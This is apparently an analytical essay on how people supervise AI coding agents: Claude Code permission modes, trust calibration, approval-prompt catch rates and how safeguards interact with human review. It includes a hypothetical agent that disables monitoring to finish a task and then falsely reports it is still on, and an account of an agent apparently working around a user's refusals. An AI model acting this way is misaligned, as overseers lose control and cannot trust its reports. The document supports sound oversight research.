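From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. It extended this to the other plans in a later version. For someone who had never chosen a mode, the software update caused an indirect mode transition. The change may have made that person safer, since in Anthropic's study the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But a user who expects a prompt before each command may wait for one that doesn't appear.

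Claude Code shows a notice the first time the change applies. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session, while in VS Code it stays until the user dismisses it. A colleague who later takes over the same terminal would see only the mode label. Two people running different versions can start in different modes after following the same instructions, much as the airline's pilots had to deal with three versions of one flight computer.

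The starting mode also depends on where the agent runs. From version 2.1.302, an unattended run started from a script with no mode set begins in Manual mode. In a terminal, Manual mode lets the user decide whether to approve a call. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. This is fail-closed and probably the safer choice, but it means that Manual mode behaves differently in the two settings.

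Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode if Claude Code did not fetch its *feature flags*, settings Anthropic delivers from its servers. Turning off telemetry, the usage data the program sends to Anthropic, could cause this. A developer who turned off telemetry for privacy could therefore change who reviewed the agent's actions, an unintended side effect in Leveson's sense.

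A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode, because Claude Code ignores the value "auto" there. But it then also ignores any default in the user's personal settings and uses the built-in default, which for a terminal session is now auto mode. By these rules, a developer whose personal settings specify Manual mode could open a project whose file contains "auto" and still start in auto mode. The documentation states each rule, but readers have to combine them to predict this outcome. VS Code has its own order of precedence and does not read the project file when choosing the starting mode.

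A keyboard shortcut creates a mode error of the older kind. Pressing Shift+Tab in plan mode normally moves the session to the next permission mode. But if the approval prompt for a plan is open, the same shortcut approves the plan, and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to leave plan mode without approving must press Escape first. The shortcut's effect depends on a condition that may have changed a moment earlier, as did the effect of the altitude selection at Bangalore.

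Claude Code also switches from auto mode back to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. This indirect transition is easier to notice than the one in Palmer's case, because the user starts seeing approval prompts. But it may still happen when the user has left the agent to work alone.

### Changes made by the agent

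In the examples so far, a person or a fixed rule changes the mode. An agent with write access to its own settings, like the one in Bell Main's project, can also change its mode.

An analyst can represent this by adding one event to the invented tool, in which the agent itself saves the Python rule. The first visible disagreement then takes three steps: the agent adds the rule in auto mode, the user switches to Manual, and a Python command runs without a prompt. This happens because the model of the tool was missing an event, not because the user forgot or misunderstood anything. Rushby's rules for pilot commands can apply at any time, and a cautious analyst would assume the same of a change by the agent unless the harness or operating system prevents it.

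An agent might weaken a safeguard simply because it is trying to finish its task. For example, if a developer told it to fix whatever was holding up a nightly job, it could treat that as permission to switch off the monitoring that blocked the job. If the developer later asked whether the monitoring was still on, the agent could wrongly say yes.

A false answer would matter even if the agent didn't mean to deceive, because it would confirm the developer's mistaken belief. In Palmer's case the display was hard to interpret, but it did show that capture was no longer armed. An agent's account of its safeguards isn't tied to their actual state in this way, so the operator needs to check their state in the harness or in a record that the agent can't edit.

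### Where the comparison with cockpits fails

Airline pilots receive far more preparation than most people who use agents. The trainees Sarter and Woods observed took classes, practised in simulators and had to pass a four-hour test that included the automation. A Claude Code user may get a notice and a link. The pilot studies don't establish whether agent users understand their modes less well than pilots, or how often they misunderstand them, because the two groups work under different conditions. A developer can stop to read a settings file, and most agent tasks don't require an answer within seconds. But the developer may also have left the agent running unattended.

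Aircraft software must pass certification, and its modes change more slowly than an agent tool's. Someone who studied Claude Code's modes carefully in July could be wrong about the default by September. A state-machine analysis of an agent harness also describes only one version and needs repeating after an update. Aircraft software has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the airline's pilots also had trouble with several software versions at once.

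The biggest difference between an autopilot and an agent is that the agent chooses its own actions. An autopilot in vertical speed mode climbs at the selected rate, so a pilot who knows the mode and the settings can usually predict what the aircraft will do. A developer who knows every permission rule can predict which requests the harness will allow, but not which of them the model will make. The agent may delete a folder, as the rules allow, when the developer expected it only to list the contents. Comparing the harness's state machine with the developer's mental model of it can't reveal this kind of surprise, because the two match.

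## How people set their trust by a stated protection

A developer who can't predict an agent's next action has to decide how far to rely on its safeguards. Few developers can check every rule, mode and sandbox setting, so most act on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes trust from *reliance*, which is behaviour. For example, a developer may doubt a sandbox and still leave an agent running in it overnight because nobody has time to watch.

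Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call relying too heavily on automation *misuse* and rejecting automation that would have helped *disuse*. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. With an agent, misuse might mean leaving cloud keys on a machine in the belief that the sandbox hides them. Disuse might mean responding to one irritating refusal by switching off an action classifier that catches most dangerous commands.

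*Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds it, and distrust falls short. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats the absence of misuse and disuse as the sign of calibrated trust. But according to Lee and See, reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and time, so this sign can be wrong. For example, a developer who doubts a sandbox but leaves it unwatched overnight may have judged it correctly and still be misusing it.

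### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide for choosing between safeguards. Suppose three safeguards stop 99%, 80% and 61% of dangerous actions, and a user expects them to stop 82%, 80% and 78%. Both sets of figures average 80%, but the actual rates span 38 percentage points and the user's expectations span only 4. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*. The user might give an agent a risky job with the weakest safeguard in place, thinking it almost as good as the strongest.

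*Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's parts and modes. A `Read` deny rule in Claude Code covers some ways of accessing a file better than others, so a single level of trust in the rule will be wrong for at least one of them.

*Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows changes over time or between situations. Bell Main's team needed it when a session moved to another repository and the same rule began to protect a different folder. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox, but she would have needed to trust it less when she connected a large one. The wording of the rule and the instruction stayed the same, so reading them would not have revealed the change.

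### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust in automation.

| Basis of trust | What the user knows | Example for a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system has done so far | It has blocked writes outside the project |
| Process | How the system works | The operating system checks each file a process tries to open |
| Purpose | What its designers built it to do | The documentation presents it as a way to contain the agent |

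People also infer one protection from another. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, does little to limit reading by default, but someone who learns that it contains the agent may assume that it blocks reading as well as writing.

Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, expected it to develop as trust between people often does, starting with observed performance, then an understanding of how the machine behaves, and finally something like faith. But in her experiments with Moray, operators who learned the automation's purpose from a written description had strong faith in it from the start. Lee and See explain that a new user has little history to go on but may have a clear statement of purpose. Most people are in that position when they first open an agent tool.

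Trust tends to be more stable when it has several bases than when it has only one. Users normally gain another basis through experience. Anyone who uses a code-completion tool for an hour, for example, sees dozens of good and bad suggestions. But people who rely on a safeguard against rare disasters see almost no evidence of how well it works.

### What 500 quiet sessions show

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in 1 session in 1,000, the safeguard works silently, and the user would notice any damage. With a perfect safeguard, the probability of 500 sessions without damage is 1. With a safeguard that does nothing, it is

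0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

Most users with no protection at all would therefore have the same clean record. Now take a user who was 90% sure from the documentation that the safeguard works. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a working safeguard and a clean record by the total probability of a clean record:

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.61) ≈ 0.94.

A user who read the documentation and began 90% sure that the safeguard works should be only 94% sure after 500 sessions without damage. A colleague who never read it and began at 50% should be 62% sure after the same number of sessions, and would need about 2,200 such sessions to reach 90%. If the safeguard does nothing, the first user has a 39% chance of finding out within 500 sessions, and only by suffering the damage it was supposed to prevent.

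A clean record is even less informative about a safeguard that works most of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their reviewing models stopped roughly nine in ten dangerous actions on test cases. A safeguard with a nine-in-ten rate would have a 95% chance of getting through 500 sessions without an incident. A user who was 90% sure that the safeguard was perfect, and otherwise thought it stopped nine in ten, should be 90.4% sure after those sessions.

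If the harness displays a message whenever it blocks something, a session with neither damage nor a message shows only that the agent attempted nothing dangerous. The probability of 500 such sessions is 0.61 whether or not the safeguard works, so the user's belief in the safeguard should stay at 90%. In the other 39% of cases, the user sees either a block message or the damage, which tells them whether the safeguard works.

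These figures are calculated as if every session carried the same risk. If dangerous actions occur mainly in unusual work, such as changes to a production database, a clean record from ordinary editing is weaker evidence of safety.

People probably don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule in any case. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared models of how 240 students judged an automated adviser in a ship-classification task. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been correct and estimated the probability that the next piece of advice would be. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it, and the most recent results had a large effect. The model that fitted best overall was a version of the *delta rule*:

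new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate).

A result is 1 for correct advice and 0 for an error. In the best-fitting version, the student normally learns slowly but switches to a faster rate after a large surprise. The students varied widely in how they learned.

The students also had a result to learn from every time, whereas an uneventful agent session doesn't test the safeguard. A user might still count that session as a success. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.05, that user's estimate would rise from 90% to 94% in ten sessions, although a careful calculation reached 94% only after 500. The students never faced this situation, so their results don't show whether users make this mistake.

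### Experiments that varied the statement

Researchers have varied what people are told about decision aids, cars and browsers. Applying their results to agent safeguards means extrapolating from those technologies.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told participants that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable when its true reliability was 75%. Participants used the aid while handling two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in the other. At first, each group expected the reliability it had been told. After the first day, the estimates of the group told 90% no longer differed from the true figure, but the group told 60% kept underrating the aid until the end. The groups differed little in how much they used it.

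This is good evidence that an inflated claim can be harmless, but the aid's users had plenty of chances to correct their beliefs. In 40 attempts, an aid that is right 75% of the time makes about 10 errors, while a user told 90% would expect 4. A safeguard that faces one dangerous action in 1,000 sessions would fail an average of 0.125 times in 500 sessions if it were 75% reliable, and 0.05 times if it were 90% reliable. No user could tell those two failure rates apart, so an inflated claim about such a safeguard could go uncorrected for years.

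The low figure also had a lasting effect, so if UT Austin's slides underrate Claude Code's deny rules, students who learned from them may keep doubting the rules even after using them successfully. Accurate figures seem to help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes earlier work in which operators who knew an aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately, while uninformed operators formed unrealistic expectations.

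False information can also change behaviour. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond to warnings. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

Drivers' behaviour changed even when everything they read was true. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness trained 90 drivers to use Cadillac's Super Cruise under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate, and neither left out important safety information.

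The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could detect and respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although the training material explicitly stated that it couldn't. On a highway drive of about 31 miles, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly returned control.

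Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. An ordinary highway drive is unlikely to include a worker standing in the lane, so, like a run of quiet sessions, it probably gave drivers little chance to discover their mistake. The experiment shows that a company can create overtrust without writing a false sentence, but it can't separate the effects of the name and the emphasis because it changed both together.

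*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each of 2,005 drivers answered questions about two of five driver-assistance systems, chosen at random and identified only by name. For every behaviour in the survey, more drivers thought it would be safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system. Although all five systems require an attentive driver, 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

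Interviewers didn't mention any car brand, but many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the difference. The survey also measured what drivers thought, not how they drove. Names such as "auto mode" and "sandbox" may raise expectations in a similar way, but a survey about cars can't show how large any such effect is.

### Explanations of private browsing

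A browser's private mode is more like an agent safeguard than a car is, because users can't see most of what it leaves unprotected. It removes local traces such as browsing history but doesn't stop an employer or internet provider from tracking what someone does online.

Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, asked 460 people in the United States to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each read one of 13 explanations of its private mode and predicted what would happen in 20 situations. Twelve came from real browsers, and the thirteenth was a control that gave only vague assurances that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe."

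In 14 of the situations, the correct answer didn't depend on the browser or the circumstances. Participants who read the vague control text answered 10.4 of these correctly on average. Only Chrome's current and previous desktop explanations produced significantly better scores, at 11.1 and 11.3. Both included a warning that employers, internet providers and websites could still see the user's activity. Opera's mobile explanation opened with "your secrets are safe", and its readers averaged 9.9, which was not significantly worse than the control.

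The wording affected some individual beliefs much more. Firefox's desktop explanation included a warning that private browsing doesn't make users anonymous and that an employer or internet provider could still know which pages they visit. The shorter mobile explanation left out this warning but mentioned "tracking protection", a feature that blocks many trackers embedded in web pages. Many readers thought this feature also protected them from tracking on the network.

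| Who could supposedly no longer track the user | Wrong after reading the desktop text | Wrong after reading the mobile text |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | 5.9% | 37.1% |
| Employer | 17.1% | 45.7% |
| Government | 8.6% | 42.9% |

The result for Brave was similar. Of those who read its desktop explanation, 13.5% wrongly thought private mode would stop an employer from tracking them, compared with 50.0% of those who read the mobile one. A vendor who shortens a description by cutting its exceptions can therefore mislead many more people.

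Longer texts can also cause errors. Firefox's desktop explanation correctly stated that the browser would save downloads. But 77.1% of its readers wrongly expected the names of downloaded files to stay in the browser's download list as well, compared with 32.4% of those who read the vague text.

Participants did well on the effects of private mode that they could see. About 97% knew that downloaded files would remain on the computer, and about 95% knew that the history menu would not record their browsing. But 56.3% believed that a user's searches would not be saved even while the user was logged into a Google account. People who used private mode more did not score measurably better.

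One participant had tested her belief by searching in private mode. Google didn't later suggest the same search, so she concluded that it hadn't saved the search, though it probably had. An agent user could make the same mistake if they asked the agent to open a protected file, saw that the Read tool was blocked, and concluded that a script couldn't read the file either.

Only about 35 people read each explanation, and the study measured their predictions about an imaginary browser. But participants had just been told to read the text carefully and could reopen it at any time, so people who glance at a notice before starting work may understand less.

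### When a user discovers that a claim is false

One unblocked dangerous action is much stronger evidence about a safeguard than hundreds of sessions without one. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one session in 1,000, and a user thinks it 80% likely that the safeguard is perfect, 10% likely that it stops nine dangerous actions in ten, and 10% likely that it does nothing. After 500 sessions without incident, a dangerous action succeeds. The safeguard can't be perfect, and the user should now be 86% sure that it does nothing, because a useless safeguard fails ten times as often as one that stops nine in ten.

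An accurate description would have reduced the loss of trust. A second user, who had read that the safeguard stops nine in ten, might have been 90% sure of that and given a 10% chance that it does nothing. After the same history, this user should still be 59% sure that the safeguard works as described, compared with 14% for the first user. So a steep loss of trust is not always an overreaction.

People may still react to errors more strongly than the evidence warrants. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that many users start with a "perfect automation" schema, in which they expect flawless performance, so errors affect their trust disproportionately.

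Experiments have produced mixed results on whether distrust of one feature spreads to others. In a simulated plant, Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. Keller and Rice found a wider effect in a simulated flight task, where participants treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one beside it. Research on trust in people and organisations suggests that people judge each one separately. Lee and See report no reliable relationship between a person's general trust and their trust in a specific individual, and find that employees trust a supervisor and an organisation for different reasons.

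How much trust a user loses in an agent may depend on what the user thinks went wrong. A developer who learns that a deny rule missed a Python script may doubt other deny rules but still trust the sandbox, which the operating system enforces. If the documentation was false, the developer has reason to doubt every other safeguard known only from that documentation. Lee and See cite research in which trust in managers suffered especially when their actions didn't match the intentions they conveyed. A user who suspects the company of misleading customers may likewise lose trust in the whole product, while one who sees an honest bug may not. None of these experiments compared the two explanations.

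Trust generally falls faster after failures than it returns after successes. If a safeguard seldom acts, experience can hardly restore trust in it. The first user in the example would need about 4,500 more quiet sessions to become 90% sure that the safeguard stops nine in ten dangerous actions, which would take more than a year at ten sessions a day.

A repair should speed this up, since the old failure isn't evidence about the repaired version. But the user usually learns of the repair from the company whose earlier statement was wrong. Participants in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study also kept their low expectations for days, despite frequent evidence that the aid was better than they thought. Lee and See write that in relationships between people, new formal rules don't restore trust after a violation of fundamental values and can weaken it further.

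Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better than sceptical people at adjusting their trust, both up and down. In an experiment they cite, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

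## What happens to oversight when a safeguard is weaker than described

Someone who trusts a safeguard may check an agent's actions less closely. If the safeguard is weak, the reduced checking can lower safety more than the safeguard raises it.

### Two chances to stop a dangerous action

Suppose a dangerous action has to get past a safeguard and then a person. Let *e* be the chance that the safeguard stops it and *h* the chance that the person does. If the two are independent, the action gets through with probability

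(1 − e)(1 − h).

A developer might stop 40% of dangerous actions when working without a safeguard, but only 10% when trusting one. These figures are made up for illustration. Without a safeguard, 60% of dangerous actions get through. With a trusted safeguard that stops a fraction e of dangerous actions, the share that gets through is 0.9 × (1 − e). If e is below one third, more dangerous actions get through than with no safeguard.

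| Share the safeguard stops | Share that gets through if the person stays alert (h = 0.4) | Share that gets through if the person relaxes (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| 20% | 48% | 72% |
| One third | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 90% | 6% | 9% |

A safeguard that stops 20% of dangerous actions cuts the share that gets through from 60% to 48% if the person relying on it knows its limits and stays alert. If that person relaxes because the documentation describes full protection, the share rises from 60% to 72%.

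For any two values of h, the safeguard breaks even when

e = (h without it − h with it) / (1 − h with it).

Independence here means that the person is just as likely to catch an action the safeguard missed as any other action. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, uses the usual calculation to show that two independent checkers who each find 70% of faults will together find 91%. She adds that people who share a task are rarely independent. They may work less hard because they know about each other, which lowers h in the model. They may also overlook the same things, which the model does not include.

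### Checking after a reliable partner

Some experimental evidence, though not from studies of AI agents, supports the assumption that people check less when a safeguard is in place. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures but left out 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

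Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. In the model, h is therefore 84% for the first group and 66% for the second. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high, so the researchers suspect that the second group looked at the boards less attentively.

According to the break-even formula, if the robot had found fewer than about 53% of the defects, a drop of that size would have made using it worse than having no robot. The robot found almost 95%, so the students and the robot together still did much better than a student alone.

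Cymek found a similar pattern between people in a task that imitated breast-cancer screening. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, but the pairs found more targets than people working alone. When the second inspectors couldn't see the marks, she found no sign of reduced effort. She also describes an earlier experiment in which people proofread a document that someone else had already checked. They missed more errors only when the first reader had been highly reliable.

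It makes sense to check less carefully only when a partner is reliable, but that requires some way to judge the partner. The second readers could see errors that the first readers had left. An agent's user seldom gets such evidence, and may check no more carefully when a safeguard is weak than when it is strong.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In 2026 Anthropic measured h for permission prompts in its own product. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

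The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw a single planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The test setting could have biased the result in either direction. A tester has little reason to protect a disposable environment, while a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its action classifier.

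The published counts allow a rough check of the independence assumption, because the classifier reviewed the same commands. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). Their overall success rate therefore overstates how much a person adds as a second check, reviewing only what the classifier allows. The combined effect is small here. If the two checks were independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, and the actual figure was 10.4%.

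Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This shows that they are willing to say no, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may often reject a plan because they want a different design.

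Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so different kinds of work may explain part of the difference.

People catch many more threats when they know what to look for. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the software consultant Wauters (2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player stopped about two thirds of the threats, compared with about one in seven for Anthropic's testers.

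The two figures aren't directly comparable because the commands were different and about 34% of those in the game were threats, whereas each tester saw one threat. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which X-ray screening researchers call the low-prevalence effect. The game therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from expecting danger and how much from seeing it often.

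Even alert players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of commands that read files outside the task, such as cloud credentials. The most commonly missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and players could see in the history above the prompt that this script sent data to an outside server. Vigilance also led to false alarms. Players blocked a harmless command to clear old build files 45% of the time, and only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

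A visible failure can restore a supervisor's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed the available checks, or code with a hidden defect that passed them. Participants readily found the faults when the checks failed. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes after running general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

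One person the researchers interviewed beforehand described how the lapse begins: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The study concerned faults in code, but a rule that fails to match a command, like a hidden defect, gives no warning.

### What developers believe their tools enforce

Recent surveys and interview studies record which protections developers set up and how they behave afterwards, and some of the interviews reveal what developers believe about enforcement. None of these studies asked developers to predict what a safeguard would block and then checked the answers against the software.

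Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer said he updates the deny list "where I don't want the agent to ever delete something." Such a list can still miss a script that deletes the protected file. Another called the repository's instruction file "the most important asset", although it enforces nothing. A third used the default settings and had hardly looked at the configuration.

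These developers put much of their effort into preparing for a task by writing instructions, setting limits and drafting a plan with the agent. Most of them rarely watched it work. Afterwards, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and read it closely instead of the code or the action log. The plan wouldn't show, for example, that the agent had deleted an unrelated folder during the task.

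The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch them. Some also felt they had very little control over what an agent did, so trust in safeguards can't be the whole reason they supervised so lightly.

A participant in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security awareness, wrote a configuration file before starting a task, partly to constrain the agent. He said it made him more confident when reviewing the output. The file also set out his code style preferences, so it was probably guidance for the model rather than a rule the harness enforced. His confidence could still have been justified if the model followed the guidance.

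*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the surveys, covered 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, while 53% restricted what the agent could access and only 20% logged or audited its actions.

Yet 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code were only slightly less likely to often approve some actions without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

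Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more freedom compensated in other ways. Greater autonomy was associated with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, but it wasn't reliably associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 110. These developers don't seem to have reviewed less closely because they had installed more protection. They may have trusted the protections that came with the tool, or the agent itself. The survey data can't distinguish these explanations, because respondents reported which safeguards they used but not what they thought those safeguards would stop.

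Developers who knew about problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

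The closest evidence on what users believe about their agents comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaved. The interviews suggest that this often meant they understood its visible output. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and some didn't know how the tool decides when to ask for permission.

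Three interviewees said they paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment because they relied on the sandbox around the agent. This is the change in h that the model assumes. Salerno and colleagues did not test whether those sandboxes were as strong as the interviewees thought. If they were, paying less attention may have been reasonable.

Another interviewee used Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. He refused several requests, and the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. He concluded that it had found a way around his refusals. It may instead have found a permitted route to the same goal, but he could not tell which had happened. Others trusted their tools without assuming that the safeguards were enforced. One said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to."

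### Standing rules and more approvals

A user can also decide in advance which actions an agent may take. This could avoid the problem of inattentive approvals, because a rule doesn't depend on the user paying attention each time the agent acts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people who don't work in software.

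Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned and 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third group, each participant first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The software followed these rules exactly.

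The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewing model, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups still completed the necessary actions at a high rate.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that reached them (66.8%), while people who reviewed every action approved 40.3%. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

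The combined-protection model fits these counts well. The rules alone blocked 31 of 245 overreach actions, so e was about 13%. Participants stopped 66 of the remaining 214, so h was about 31%, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything. With h that low, the rules would have had to block about 42% of the overreach on their own for the combined protection to match that 60%.

It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules had dealt with the worst cases, which is the effect the model assumes. They may also have taken a prompt they had requested as a sign that things were working as planned. Yan didn't measure either belief and says the experiment can't identify the cause. The group with rules saw only the actions its rules sent back, but this can't explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of all its overreach actions went through.

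Part of the trouble was that people didn't turn their preferences into firm limits. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking necessary work, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Before the task, participants had said which example actions an assistant should never take. When 56 of these later came up for approval as overreach under an "ask" rule, participants approved 24.

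Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a user's sense of control would not have revealed which design protected them least.

The experiment has clear limits. It lasted about 11 minutes, involved no real money or messages, and changed several things at once. Yan assigned all the participants recruited later to the group with rules, although the result was similar when those participants were excluded. The software enforced every rule as written, so the result shows that adding a weak but accurately described safeguard can coincide with worse protection. It does not show that a misleading description caused the worse protection.

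### Where people already catch little

The model's worrying result comes from assuming that an undistracted developer stops 40% of dangerous actions, but Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. If people catch so few anyway, it would seem that a false safeguard can't reduce oversight by much.

For approval prompts, this objection is largely correct. Suppose someone catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, then stops paying attention altogether because of a safeguard. By the break-even formula, the safeguard needs to block only 13.6% of dangerous commands to make up for the loss. If the person was catching only 5%, the rate seen after 50 prompts, the safeguard needs to block only 5%.

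| Person | h without the safeguard | h with it | Share the safeguard must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester late in a session | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0% | 13.6% |
| Developer in the opening example | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Player expecting threats | 66% | 5% | 64% |

Every number in the second column of figures is an assumption. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, far above any of these thresholds. So even if the classifier had been described as perfect and the testers had stopped reading the commands, it would still have protected most of them better than their own review did.

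A false description of the safeguard would do the most harm to the minority of users who would otherwise have reviewed each command closely. Anthropic calls replacing careful manual approval with the classifier "arguably a regression".

### Decisions made before any prompt

The objection also assumes that a person's only contribution is to answer prompts. But the user has already decided which files and accounts the agent can reach, where it runs, how long it works unattended and whether a backup exists. These decisions affect how many dangerous actions the agent has a chance to attempt and how much damage each one does. The expected damage over a period is

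N × (1 − e)(1 − h) × D,

where N is the number of dangerous attempts and D is the average damage from one that succeeds.

Suppose a developer has no safeguard and almost never catches anything at a prompt. Because she knows this, she gives the agent a copy of the database, makes daily backups and runs the agent only during the working day. Then she installs a sandbox that she believes will contain any mistake, so she connects the agent to the real database, lets it run overnight and stops making daily backups. The figures below are again invented.

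| | No safeguard | Trusted sandbox that stops nothing | Trusted sandbox that stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts per year | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that she stops each one | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Work lost per success | 1 hour | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Expected loss per year | 9.5 hours | 600 hours | 60 hours |

Her attention to prompts hardly changes, but her expected loss rises more than sixtyfold with the useless sandbox. Even the sandbox that stops 90% of dangerous attempts leaves her worse off than before, and it would have to stop more than 98% for her to break even. This result depends entirely on how much N and D grow. A developer who changed neither would benefit from almost any safeguard.

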